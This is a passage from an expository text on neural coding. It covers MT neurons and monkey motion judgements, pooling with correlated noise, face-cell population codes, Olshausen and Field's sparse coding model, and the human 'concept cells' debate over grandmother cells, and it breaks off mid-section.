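The strongest result for single cells came from the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where most neurons respond to motion in one direction and little or not at all to motion in the opposite direction. In *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989) measured how well monkeys could judge the direction of motion and how well the responses of single MT neurons distinguished it. Earlier comparisons had usually found that only the best cortical neurons came near an animal's performance, but those comparisons often used neural and behavioural data collected at different times, under different conditions or even in different species.

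*The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) describes the experiment in full, with recordings from 216 neurons in three monkeys. On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. A certain percentage of the dots moved together, and the rest appeared at random. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the dots had moved in, and received a drop of water or juice if it was right. The experimenters fitted the patch to the receptive field of the neuron they were recording from, set the dots to the neuron's preferred speed, and made its preferred direction one of the two choices.

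They then had to convert spike counts into a measure they could compare with a monkey's choices. Suppose a neuron fires 12, 15, 18, 20 and 22 spikes on five trials with weak motion in its preferred direction, and 8, 10, 13, 14 and 16 on five trials with equally weak motion in the opposite direction. An observer receives one count from each list, without knowing which is which, and always guesses that the larger one came from the preferred direction. The guess is right for 21 of the 25 possible pairs, or 84%. The neurometric curve plots this percentage against the strength of the motion, and the psychometric curve plots the monkey's own percentage of correct choices in the same way.

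Britten and colleagues fitted both curves with the function

p = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(c/α)^β],

where p is the proportion correct, c is the percentage of dots that move together, and β sets the steepness. When c equals α, the result is about 82% correct, and they took α as the threshold. One neuron had a threshold of 4.4%, against 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials. Other pairs were much further apart. In one experiment the neuron needed 14.8% and the monkey only 3.7%, while in another the neuron needed 4.7% and the monkey 13.0%. Across the whole sample, the ratio of the two thresholds averaged about 1. The 1989 paper concluded that a monkey's judgements in this task could depend on a relatively small number of neurons.

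The comparison favours the neuron in some respects. A monkey sees one stimulus per trial, whereas the calculation compares two spike counts, as if the observer had a second neuron with the opposite preference. The experimenters also tailored the task to each neuron, and few neurons would be so well matched to a stimulus outside the laboratory. The calculation uses all the spikes from two seconds, even if the monkey decided sooner.

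A good match also leaves open whether the monkey uses MT at all. Daniel Salzman and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 1990 and 1992. They used microstimulation, passing a weak current through the electrode while a monkey judged the dots. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer similar directions, so the current excited a group with similar tuning. The monkeys then reported the group's preferred direction more often, as if more of the dots had been moving that way. This is much better evidence of causation than a match between two curves, but because the current excited a cluster of neurons, it cannot show that any single one was decisive.

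### Best neuron or pooled neurons

Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, reviewed two accounts of how an animal might combine signals from many neurons into one judgement. Barlow favoured the lower envelope principle, in which the neurons most sensitive to a stimulus set the limit of perception and the less sensitive ones hardly matter. The animal detects the stimulus as soon as any one neuron passes its criterion, and that neuron may differ from trial to trial. In a pooling model, the brain adds the signals, so several neurons that each fall short of the criterion can exceed it together.

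The closest fit to Barlow's principle came from human touch. Åke Vallbo and Roland Johansson recorded from a single nerve fibre in a volunteer's hand while a probe pressed a hundredth of a millimetre into the skin. The fibre fired on 17 of 30 trials, and the volunteer felt the touch on 16 of those 17 and no others. But Parker and Newsome knew of no other example of such close agreement in recordings from human nerves. In the crease of the palm, the fibres were about ten times as sensitive as the person, so some of the information they carried was lost before the person made a judgement.

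Pooling at first seemed unable to explain the MT results. Averaging N equally good neurons reduces independent noise by a factor of √N, so a monkey that pooled 100 of them should have a threshold ten times lower than a single neuron's. The measured thresholds were about equal. Barlow's principle explains this easily, because a monkey that relies on its best neurons should do about as well as they do.

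Averaging removes noise only if it differs from neuron to neuron. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation ρ, meaning that their responses to the same stimulus tend to rise and fall together from trial to trial, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N,

where σ² is the variance of one neuron. As N grows, this approaches ρσ² and not zero. Researchers had measured such correlations in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys in four studies, and most fell between 0.05 and 0.20. Even these small values make a large difference to how much averaging reduces the noise:

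| Neurons averaged | Noise independent | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times less | 2.6 times less | 1.9 times less |
| 100 | 10 times less | 4.1 times less | 2.2 times less |
| 1,000 | 32 times less | 4.4 times less | 2.2 times less |

Researchers had already met the problem in the 1970s, in nerve fibres that respond to cooling of the skin. A probe touched the endings of some 50 to 70 fibres, but people detected temperature changes only about as well as averaging 16 independent fibres would allow. A correlation of 0.05 across 50 fibres would also explain their performance, although nobody had measured the actual correlation.

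Michael Shadlen and colleagues applied this reasoning to MT in 1996. They simulated monkeys that added up the activity of two pools of neurons with opposite preferences and chose the direction with the larger total. The simulated neurons had the response strengths, variability and correlations that the group had measured in MT. With at least 70 to 100 neurons in each pool, the model reproduced the real monkeys' thresholds, and larger pools made almost no difference. A single neuron can therefore match the monkey's performance even when the monkey pools a hundred, so the 1989 result does not show that the monkey relies on single cells. The 1996 paper came largely from the people who had found the match. Shadlen, Britten, Newsome and Movshon wrote both it and the 1992 paper, which had already left both possibilities open.

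Correlation alone did not close the gap, because by the table's figures a large pool of good neurons should still do two to four times better than one of them. Shadlen's group made up the difference by including many insensitive neurons in the pools and by adding decision noise, which nobody had measured directly. The model also depends on which neurons share noise. Subtracting one pool from the other cancels any noise that raises both equally, just as the difference between two units was unaffected by contrast in the earlier example with two faces. Only noise that neurons with the same preference share more with each other than with the opposite pool limits the decision. The researchers who had measured correlations in MT did find higher correlations between neurons with similar preferences.

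A second measurement helped to choose between the accounts. When the same weak stimulus appears many times, a monkey sometimes chooses one direction and sometimes the other. An observer who knew one neuron's spike count could predict every choice if the choice depended on that neuron alone, but would be right only half the time if it depended on a huge pool of independent neurons. For MT neurons, these predictions were right 56% of the time on average, and about 70% for the best neurons. A large pool with correlated noise can produce these values. Shadlen's group also tried a model closer to the lower envelope principle, but it fitted less well and worked only if it drew on neurons with a wide range of sensitivities. Correlation also makes any particular neuron's result harder to interpret, since a neuron that the monkey ignores would predict the choice if it shared noise with neurons that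 the monkey uses.

### Populations of face cells

Researchers studying face cells asked how neurons tell many items apart, whereas the question in MT was how precisely neurons measure one quantity. Malcolm Young and Shigeru Yamane (1992) analysed face cells in monkeys as a population and found that small groups often carried enough information to identify a particular face. In the inferior temporal cortex, the pattern across cells reflected the physical features of the faces. In a neighbouring area, it was related to other things, such as the face's familiarity. Young and Yamane called this a sparse population code.

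Edmund Rolls and his colleagues measured, in bits, how much information a neuron's firing gives about which face is present. Face cells were highly selective for faces as a category but much less selective for individual faces. For a quarter of the cells that Rolls and Tovee (1995) tested, the best face produced more than ten times the response to the best non-face picture. One neuron provided 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 bits about the three faces that excited it most, but an average of only 0.55 bits over 20 faces. Some of this information came from faces that made the neuron fire less than usual, since a low rate also narrows down which face is present. This counts against the view, suggested by Barlow's fifth dogma, that a neuron matters only when it fires strongly.

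The information that neurons carried about which of 20 faces a monkey was seeing rose almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Rolls (2000), in *Functions of the Primate Temporal Lobe Cortical Visual Areas*, took this as direct evidence against a local code, in which each face has its own neuron. The number of faces that a local code can identify grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but it grows exponentially if each neuron adds a fixed amount of information. Rolls calculated that 15 neurons could encode 192 faces, 20 could encode 768 and 35 could encode 49,152, a fourfold increase for every five neurons added.

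These numbers are extrapolations from experiments with 20 faces. They assume an optimal decoder, and a face counts as encoded if the decoder identifies it correctly half the time. They also apply only to neurons already known to carry information about faces. A cell that received inputs at random from a region where 5% of neurons were face-selective would need inputs from 20 times as many neurons. The experimenters recorded most of the neurons at different times, so the calculation leaves out any noise the neurons shared.

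Later simultaneous recordings gave similar results, and another group found that even adjacent neurons carried information that was about 80% independent. These results are compatible with the MT findings. The pooled MT neurons all measure nearly the same thing, so adding more of them helps little once their shared noise dominates. Face cells have different response profiles across many faces, so each can add information that the others lack. How much a hundred cells improve on one therefore depends on how similar the cells are.

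Rolls presents his results as a refutation of Barlow, whom he credits with the idea that one or a few grandmother cells represent each object. The results are strong evidence against a code made only of such cells. The neurons were more broadly tuned than Barlow had expected, but his fourth dogma allowed several active neurons per percept, so the results are weaker evidence against it. Rolls accepts that there could be a few grandmother cells among the many neurons that responded to nothing he showed. He considers this unlikely because cortical neurons usually fire a little spontaneously, so an experimenter can find them and then test them with a wide range of objects.

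### Too many things and too much fragility

Critics of grandmother cells often argue that the world contains too many things for each to have its own cell, and that losing a cell would mean losing the concept of that thing. Both objections are to a version of the idea with exactly one cell per thing, but even Lettvin's imaginary surgeon found thousands of cells for a mother.

The argument that the brain has too few neurons for grandmother cells fails for familiar things, even if each has many copies of its cell. Suppose a person knows 100,000 people, places and objects, and has 1,000 cells for each. That takes 100 million cells, roughly a thousandth of the neurons in a human brain. The argument does work against a separate cell for every complete scene, because possible scenes far outnumber neurons, and copies would require even more cells. A grandmother cell avoids this problem because it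 responds the same way however the grandmother looks, but other cells must then represent her appearance, as in Barlow's scheme of cardinal cells.

Fragility matters even less when several cells represent the same thing. Földiák's arithmetic implies that if 10% of all neurons die at random, the chance of losing all ten cells that represent a thing is one in ten billion. Distributed codes aren't automatically safer. If the 90° cell in the motor example dies, the population vector points at 16° instead of 30°, but with a hundred evenly spaced cells, losing one shifts the vector by at most about 0.6°. In both kinds of code, most of the protection comes from having enough cells. Copies are more vulnerable if they lie side by side, because a small injury could destroy them all. If they share inputs, they also share noise, so they protect against cell death better than against error.

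The counting argument still shows that a local code needs many more neurons than a distributed one. On Rolls's extrapolation, 35 neurons could distinguish 49,152 faces, while a local code with ten copies of each cell would need almost half a million. A brain has enough neurons to do that for faces, but the extra copies add little new information.

Hinton and colleagues raised a different difficulty, which copies make worse. Before a network with local representations can learn a new concept, it has to find a spare unit that already has the right connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit is connected to six particular others is one in a million. A distributed network avoids this search because it can create a new pattern by slightly adjusting many existing connections. The objection is weaker, however, if a concept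 needs fewer connections. If it needs three, about one suitable unit should exist, and if it needs two, about a hundred.

Copies also don't help with generalization. When a person learns that chimpanzees like onions, they will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. If the two apes have overlapping patterns, changing the connections for one automatically changes those for the other. Changing the connections of a thousand identical chimpanzee cells does not change those of the gorilla cells. A local network can still generalize if activity spreads from each unit to units for similar things, but then thinking of a chimpanzee activates many different units, and Hinton and colleagues concede that such a network is hard to tell apart from a distributed one. The main difference they could still find was that the local network has a particular unit for each concept, which makes it easy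 to attach a name.

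## Sparse coding and the first learned dictionaries, 1996 to 1997

Barlow's second dogma was that sensory systems represent the stimulus completely with as few active neurons as possible. It did not include a procedure for using a collection of images to work out which features the neurons should detect.

In 1990, Peter Földiák published a network that learned such features. As Foldiak and Endres describe it, the network combines three mechanisms. A connection from an input to an output unit strengthens when both are active. Output units inhibit each other, and the inhibition grows between units that often fire together, which discourages them from detecting the same thing. Each unit also adjusts its own threshold so that it doesn't fire too often or too rarely. 伊達's lecture notes *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2005) describe a test with 16 output units, in which the inputs were vertical and horizontal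 lines on an 8 × 8 grid of pixels. The grid has 16 full lines, so one unit per line is enough to describe every picture. But the network had no explicit measure of how much information its code lost, and photographs have no known list of parts.

### A cost for error and a cost for activity

Two psychologists at Cornell University supplied the missing measure. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), treat a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of simpler patches:

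I(x, y) ≈ a₁φ₁(x, y) + a₂φ₂(x, y) + … + aₙφₙ(x, y).

I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y). Each φᵢ is a basis function, a pattern the size of the patch, which the model learns and uses for every image. Each aᵢ is a coefficient, the amount of that pattern in this patch, and it can be negative. Later researchers called the set of basis functions a dictionary.

The model looks for the basis functions and coefficients that minimize

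E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term sums the squared reconstruction errors over all pixels, so it corresponds to the "complete" part of Barlow's dogma. The second term penalizes activity. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for the function S and got similar results. All three penalize one large coefficient less than several moderate ones with the same sum of squares. The constant σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparseness.

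Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed while the coefficients for one patch settle. Apart from constant factors, each coefficient changes at the rate

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ),

where bᵢ measures how well the patch matches φᵢ, Cᵢⱼ measures how much φᵢ and φⱼ overlap, and S′ is the slope of S. To get bᵢ, one multiplies the patch and the basis function pixel by pixel and adds the products. Cᵢⱼ is the same calculation for two basis functions. A good match therefore pushes a coefficient up, competition from active units with overlapping basis functions pushes it down, and the penalty pulls it towards zero.

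In the second step, the coefficients stay fixed and each basis function changes slightly:

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩.

Î is the reconstructed patch, η is a small learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. Each update adds to each basis function a little of what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, in proportion to how active that function was. The model also keeps rescaling the basis functions, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by making them larger and the coefficients smaller.

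### What the model learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The functions began as random noise and stabilized after about 4,000 updates, using about 400,000 patches. Most ended up localized, oriented and band-pass, meaning that each covered a small part of the patch, had a preferred angle and responded to a limited range of spatial scales. The simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex have the same three properties.

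The basis functions matched simple cells well but not exactly. On average, they spanned 1.1 octaves of fineness (an octave is a doubling) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and 2 times for simple cells. The code also became sparser. With a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance, the entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 bits for the initial random functions to 4.0 bits after training.

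Efficient coding alone would not have produced this result. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, finds perpendicular patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible, using only correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, point out that describing a line or an edge takes at least three points, because any two points lie on some line. When they applied principal component analysis to natural images, the patterns spread across the whole patch and most resembled no known receptive field. Images with the same pairwise correlations but no real edges gave patterns that looked identical. The sparseness penalty can capture the structure that principal component analysis misses. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered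 the components even when they overlapped.

### More basis functions than dimensions

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions. A dictionary with more basis functions than pixels is always overcomplete. The 1996 dictionary had only 192 functions for 256 pixels, but it may still have been overcomplete because the researchers had filtered out the finest detail, leaving fewer than 256 effective dimensions. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, later used 1,536 units for 256 pixels. They justified this by noting that the primary visual cortex has many more neurons than the relay station that supplies its input.

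An overcomplete dictionary can reconstruct the same input exactly in infinitely many ways. Suppose an image has two pixels with values (3, 4), and the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). For any number t, the coefficients (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t) reproduce the image exactly, so the reconstruction error is always zero and can't be used to choose among them.

| Exact solution | Coefficients (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
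|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | (3, 4, 0) | 25 | 7 |
| Least squares | (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 12.5 | 6 |
| Sparse | (0, 0, 5) | 25 | 5 |

The least-squares solution, which has the smallest sum of squares, spreads the activity over all three elements. The solution that uses only d₃ has the smallest sum of absolute values and is the only exact solution with just one active element. In the full objective, the penalty also shrinks this coefficient a little. If S is |x| and λ and σ are both 1, the minimum is at a₃ = 4.5, which reduces the activity but leaves a small error.

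Favoring sparseness does not always identify the true causes. If the input is (4, 4) because d₁ and d₂ are each present with strength 4, the sum of absolute values is 8. The same input equals d₁ + 5d₃, with a sum of only 6, so the method picks the wrong pair. Two dimensions are too few to identify two causes at once from three elements.

About a decade later, mathematicians working on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, showed how much room is enough. Suppose there are N possible causes, at most K are active at once, and each of M measurements is a weighted sum of the causes. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give the condition for recovering the causes with high probability as

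M > c · K log(N/K),

where c is a constant. With 10,000 possible causes and 10 active ones, K log(N/K) is about 69 in natural logarithms, so a modest multiple of 69 measurements can replace 10,000. Doubling the number of possible causes raises the figure only to 76, whereas doubling the number of active ones raises it to 124.

The guarantee requires that the causes are sparse, the measurements are linear, the observer knows the weights, and the weights keep different sparse combinations of causes distinct, as random weights usually do. Sparse coding has to learn the weights from many examples, and can at best recover the causes up to their order and scale. Searching directly for the solution with the fewest active elements is impractical for large dictionaries, so many algorithms minimize the sum of absolute values instead. Zylberberg and colleagues caution that natural images may not meet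 the conditions under which the two methods give the same answer. The theory therefore shows that a sparse code can reveal hidden causes, but not that the learned basis functions are the causes of natural images.

### One neuron for each basis function

In the network version of the model, a separate output unit computes each coefficient. If the units are neurons, each dictionary element has its own neuron, and the neuron's meaning is its basis function. The model therefore supports explanations in terms of single cells, as Barlow's scheme did.

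Recording from one cell at a time should then work reasonably well. Olshausen and Field tried the equivalent in their model by mapping each unit's response to single spots of light. The receptive fields closely resembled the basis functions but were somewhat smaller, because competition makes units more selective. Such a map still can't fully predict a unit's response to a whole image. In the two-pixel example, d₁ matches the input (3, 4) quite well, but its coefficient in the sparse solution is zero because d₃ accounts for the whole input. In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field suggested that this kind of competition could explain why simple cells' responses deviate slightly from a weighted sum of their inputs.

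Reconstruction alone does not require one neuron per element, because a population could carry the same coefficients along directions in its activity space, with every neuron active for a mixture of basis functions. Foldiak and Endres observe that an invertible linear transformation can greatly change a code's sparseness without changing which outputs a linear reader can learn from it. They mention an alternative definition, under which a code is as sparse as the sparsest version any such transformation can produce. By that definition, a population could have a sparse code even if none of its neurons were selective.

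The one-to-one assignment of features to neurons in the 1996 model comes from penalizing the activity of individual neurons, which is reasonable for a brain because spikes use energy. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers later applied to language models, have a similar objective but reconstruct the activity of a network's units instead of an image. Each dictionary element is therefore a direction across many units, so researchers can use the method to look for features that single units do not represent.

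### Does the visual cortex use a sparse code?

Animals raised with abnormal vision provide a demanding test, because a model has to predict how their receptive fields change. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to six such conditions. All three closely matched the changes experimenters had observed in all six. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* used recordings from monkeys to compare models that predict the responses of visual neurons. Models that started from features learned by sparse coding did much better than those that started from standard striped patches, especially for neurons with complex preferences.

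A good match does not show that the brain optimizes for sparseness in particular. Olshausen and Field expected that an algorithm seeking statistically independent outputs would learn similar receptive fields. They also conjectured that its outputs would be sparse, and Foldiak and Endres report that the two approaches are formally equivalent under certain conditions. The receptive fields may therefore be better evidence about the structure of natural images than about whether the cortex optimizes for sparseness or independence.

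The original model also missed some of the variety in real receptive fields, including small ones with no preferred orientation. Its units exchanged continuous values, whereas neurons send spikes, and critics doubted that synapses could follow its learning rule. Olshausen and Field had said that a local network could implement the rule by feeding the outputs back to form a reconstruction and learning from the remaining error. Zylberberg and colleagues objected that the error at one pixel depends on every unit's activity and weights, which a single synapse is unlikely to have access to. The rule is therefore local only if some cells in the cortex carry the error signal.

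Zylberberg and colleagues avoided the problem with SAILnet, a network of spiking neurons based on Földiák's design. Each synapse changes according to its own strength and the activity of the two cells it connects. The group proved that when activity is sparse and uncorrelated, these rules approximate the non-local one. After training on natural images, SAILnet had the same range of receptive field shapes as simple cells in macaques, including the small unoriented ones. This shows that local rules can learn such a code, but not that the cortex uses these particular rules. Lian, Meffin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A biologically plausible neural model of visual pathways based on efficient coding* that some supposedly realistic models let a synapse switch between excitation and inhibition as it learns, which real synapses do not do. Passing SAILnet's inhibition through separate cells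 would avoid this.

Recordings from young ferrets raised a different doubt. Pietro Berkes and colleagues found that activity in the visual cortex of ferrets watching films of natural scenes became less sparse with age, whereas a cortex learning a sparse code might be expected to become sparser. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that the trend depends on where learning starts. When they ran Olshausen and Field's program with large random basis functions, activity became sparser during training. With small ones, the large coefficients needed for a good reconstruction incurred heavy penalties, so activity began very sparse and became less so. Because the theory is compatible with either trend, the ferret results neither refute nor support it.

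It is also unclear how sparse the adult cortex is. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* cites average selectivity values of 0.49 and 0.41 for single cells in two monkeys that viewed small patches of natural images, on a scale from 0 (an equal response to every image) to 1 (extreme selectivity). These values do not measure the sparseness of the population. Researchers have also reported dense activity in the visual cortex, and the theory has no threshold at which a code counts as sparse. Larger images produce sparser responses, so tests with small patches probably underestimate the sparseness of normal vision.

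Olshausen and Field acknowledged that their model covered only the spatial properties of simple cells. It did not explain why some of these cells prefer one direction of motion, and a weighted sum of patterns poorly describes the highly non-linear responses at later stages of vision. They hoped to extend sparse coding to those stages and predict receptive fields that nobody had yet found.

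## Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe, 2000 to 2026

Barlow's fourth dogma was about neurons at much later stages of processing than the simple cells of the visual cortex, each representing something about as complex as a word. The most striking candidates come from the human medial temporal lobe (MTL), which contains the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex. People need this region to form memories of facts and events. Researchers can record from it because surgeons implant electrodes in some patients with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Doctors choose the sites only for clinical reasons. The electrodes stay in for 7 to 10 days, and fine wires at their tips pick up spikes from nearby cells.

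In 2000, Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried reported neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that responded most strongly to one category of picture. In later recordings, the group found units that seemed more specific. One responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, and another only to pictures of the Beatles.

### The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry units

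Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, searched systematically for such units in eight patients. In a screening session, they showed a patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after interviewing the patient. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had excited at least one unit. A typical testing session had about 89 pictures of 14 people or things. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it contained a human face.

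A unit counted as responding to a picture if it passed two tests. Its median spike count between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared had to exceed the baseline average by five standard deviations, and it had to be at least two. The 21 testing sessions gave these results:

| | Number of units |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Responded invariantly to a person, landmark, animal or object | 51 |
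| Did so for two different people or things | 8 of the 51 |
| Responded to a person or thing and to its written name | 8 of the 132 |

Only 343 of the 993 units were single neurons. The other 650 were multi-units, mixtures of spikes from several neighbouring cells that the researchers could not separate. The responsive units were highly selective, reacting to an average of 2.8% of the pictures.

To test for invariance, the group measured how well a unit's spike counts separated the pictures of one person from all the other pictures. They used the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the same pairwise comparison that gave 21 out of 25 for the MT neuron earlier. Here each pair is a picture of the person and a picture of something else, and ties count as half. An area of 0.5 means that the unit doesn't distinguish the person at all, and an area of 1 means that it does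 so perfectly. The group repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures, and called a unit invariant only if the real set gave a larger area than all 99.

This test slightly favours a positive result, because the researchers applied it to a person only if at least one picture of that person had already evoked a response. But if one picture out of seven evoked a response and the other six did no better than chance, the area would be only about 0.57, whereas the areas for the 51 invariant units ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94.

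The best-known unit was in one patient's left posterior hippocampus. It fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures. It produced an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of Aniston appeared, compared with 0.02 spikes in a baseline period of 700 milliseconds. The unit did not fire when a picture showed Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, so her presence in a picture was not always enough to make it fire.

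A unit in another patient's right anterior hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to other images of Catwoman. A face, a masked costume and a string of letters share no visual feature, so the unit must have depended on something the patient had learned.

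In a third case, a multi-unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the response matched the patient's belief rather than the buildings' actual identities. A visual resemblance between the buildings could explain both the response and the patient's mistake, but the multi-unit also fired to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower". Researchers later called MTL neurons of this kind concept cells.

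### Are they grandmother cells?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found grandmother cells. Some units responded to more than one person or object. Sessions lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knows. If each cell responded to just one thing, they should hardly ever have found a picture that activated one in so short a time, yet they did so repeatedly.

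Of the eight units that responded to two people or things, only two were single neurons. The other six were multi-units, which could combine separate cells for the two people or things, so they are weaker evidence that one neuron can have two preferences.

The argument from luck needs a calculation. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. If the screening pictures show 94 of the 10,000 at random, they will include a given cell's favourite with a probability of 94/10,000, or about 0.9%. In fact, about 13% of units responded. If every cell responds to k of the 10,000 things instead, the probability of finding at least one of them is

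1 − (1 − k/10,000)⁹⁴.

This equals 13% when k is about 15. The 13% comes from the testing sessions, for which the group chose pictures that had already excited cells. This selection does not undermine the comparison, because if the electrodes still picked up the same cells, dropping the pictures that had excited none of them would hardly change the number of responsive units. The multi-units do not explain the excess either, since the single neurons responded more often (19%) than the multi-units (10%).

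The pictures were also not a random sample, which is a more serious problem. The group deliberately showed celebrities and other things that the patient knew well, and these may have far more cells than a distant acquaintance does. If each cell responded to only one thing, the 94 things shown would need about 14 times their equal share of cells to produce the observed rate. The MTL could also produce that rate if it kept cells for only about 700 things at a time, because 94 is 13% of 700. Neither assumption is absurd for a memory system. The calculation is therefore evidence against grandmother cells divided equally among everything a person knows, but not against grandmother cells concentrated on what currently matters to that person.

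### How many cells carry a concept?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, replaced this rough argument with a statistical estimate. They defined sparseness, a, as the probability that a neuron responds to a random stimulus. If a patient knows U things, a is 1/U for a grandmother cell and 1/2 in a fully distributed code. They began by treating every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If one neuron then responds to s out of S pictures, the probability density for its sparseness is

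f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′,

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S, and the last exponent, S − s, is the number of pictures that evoked no response. The average of this distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2). A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 therefore gives an estimate of about 2%, but a neuron that responds to none still gives about 1%. Data from one silent neuron cannot push the estimate any lower. Waydo and colleagues got round this by deriving a distribution for a whole session, from the number of neurons that responded and the number of pictures that excited at least one of them.

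They applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions in 11 patients. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the average distribution of sparseness had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. Lowering the threshold to three raised the mean to 1.2% and the peak to 0.70%. They concluded that sparseness most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

To convert these percentages into numbers of cells, Waydo and colleagues assumed that the two medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons and that an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects. At 0.54%, a typical picture activates about 5 million neurons, and each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 objects. At 0.23%, a picture activates a little over 2 million neurons, and each responds to roughly 20 to 70 objects.

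The estimate comes from a simplified model that treats a neuron as either responding or not, treats pictures and neurons as independent, and gives all neurons the same sparseness. The model fits the data less well than the group suggested. For an average session, a sparseness of 0.54% predicts that 15.9 units will respond and 17.9 pictures will evoke a response. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. A sparseness of 0.23% would predict 7.7 units, which is almost exact, but only about 8 pictures. No single value fits both numbers, because fewer units responded than the model predicts and each of them responded to more pictures. This pattern would appear if cells differed in selectivity, or if the picture sets included several views of the same person, since the model counts each view as a separate thing.

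Waydo and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound, partly because they used familiar stimuli and partly because an electrode misses most of the cells around it. In one part of the hippocampus, a four-wire electrode has 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify only 1 to 5 of them, and most of the rest stay silent for the whole session. Földiák had raised this problem, noting that a cell may go uncounted if its preferred stimulus is never shown.

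This bias also weakens the argument from luck. If the same proportions held in these patients, the responsive cells would make up only about 0.1% to 0.6% of the neurons within range, less than the 0.9% expected under the strict grandmother cell hypothesis. Nobody knows why the silent cells are silent, and they may have nothing to do with recognizing things. Until someone finds out, the fact that the 2005 group found responsive units easily cannot rule out cells that respond to only one thing.

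Waydo and colleagues also considered the possibility that the neurons signal how familiar or recent something is. If so, a neuron might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, but a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons. Their estimate of how many neurons respond to a concept is therefore more robust than their estimate of how many concepts a neuron responds to.

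### A dispute about definitions

Recordings like these led the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers to defend grandmother cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). The paper challenges the claim, central to the work of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, that the mind and brain store knowledge in distributed form. Bowers defines a grandmother cell as one that codes for one familiar thing and does not directly help to represent anything else, so an observer can interpret its output without looking at other cells. Many cells may code for the same thing. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers adds that the theory covers only familiar items, and that nobody ever proposed single neurons for unfamiliar words, new faces or new thoughts.

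Two replies to Bowers appeared in 2010. In *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, Plaut and McClelland argued that he took too narrow a view of distributed representations. A network can develop very selective units and still use patterns across many of them, so finding a selective neuron does not show which theory is right. They admitted that distributed theories did not easily explain some neural and behavioural data, but thought the localist alternative had deeper problems and was barely worked out. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had both worked on the 2005 experiment, complained that the two sides used the same words differently. Bowers counted sparse codes as a kind of distributed code, whereas neuroscientists usually contrast the two. Bowers answered both papers in the same issue of *Psychological Review*.

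Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks what evidence would count against each version of the idea:

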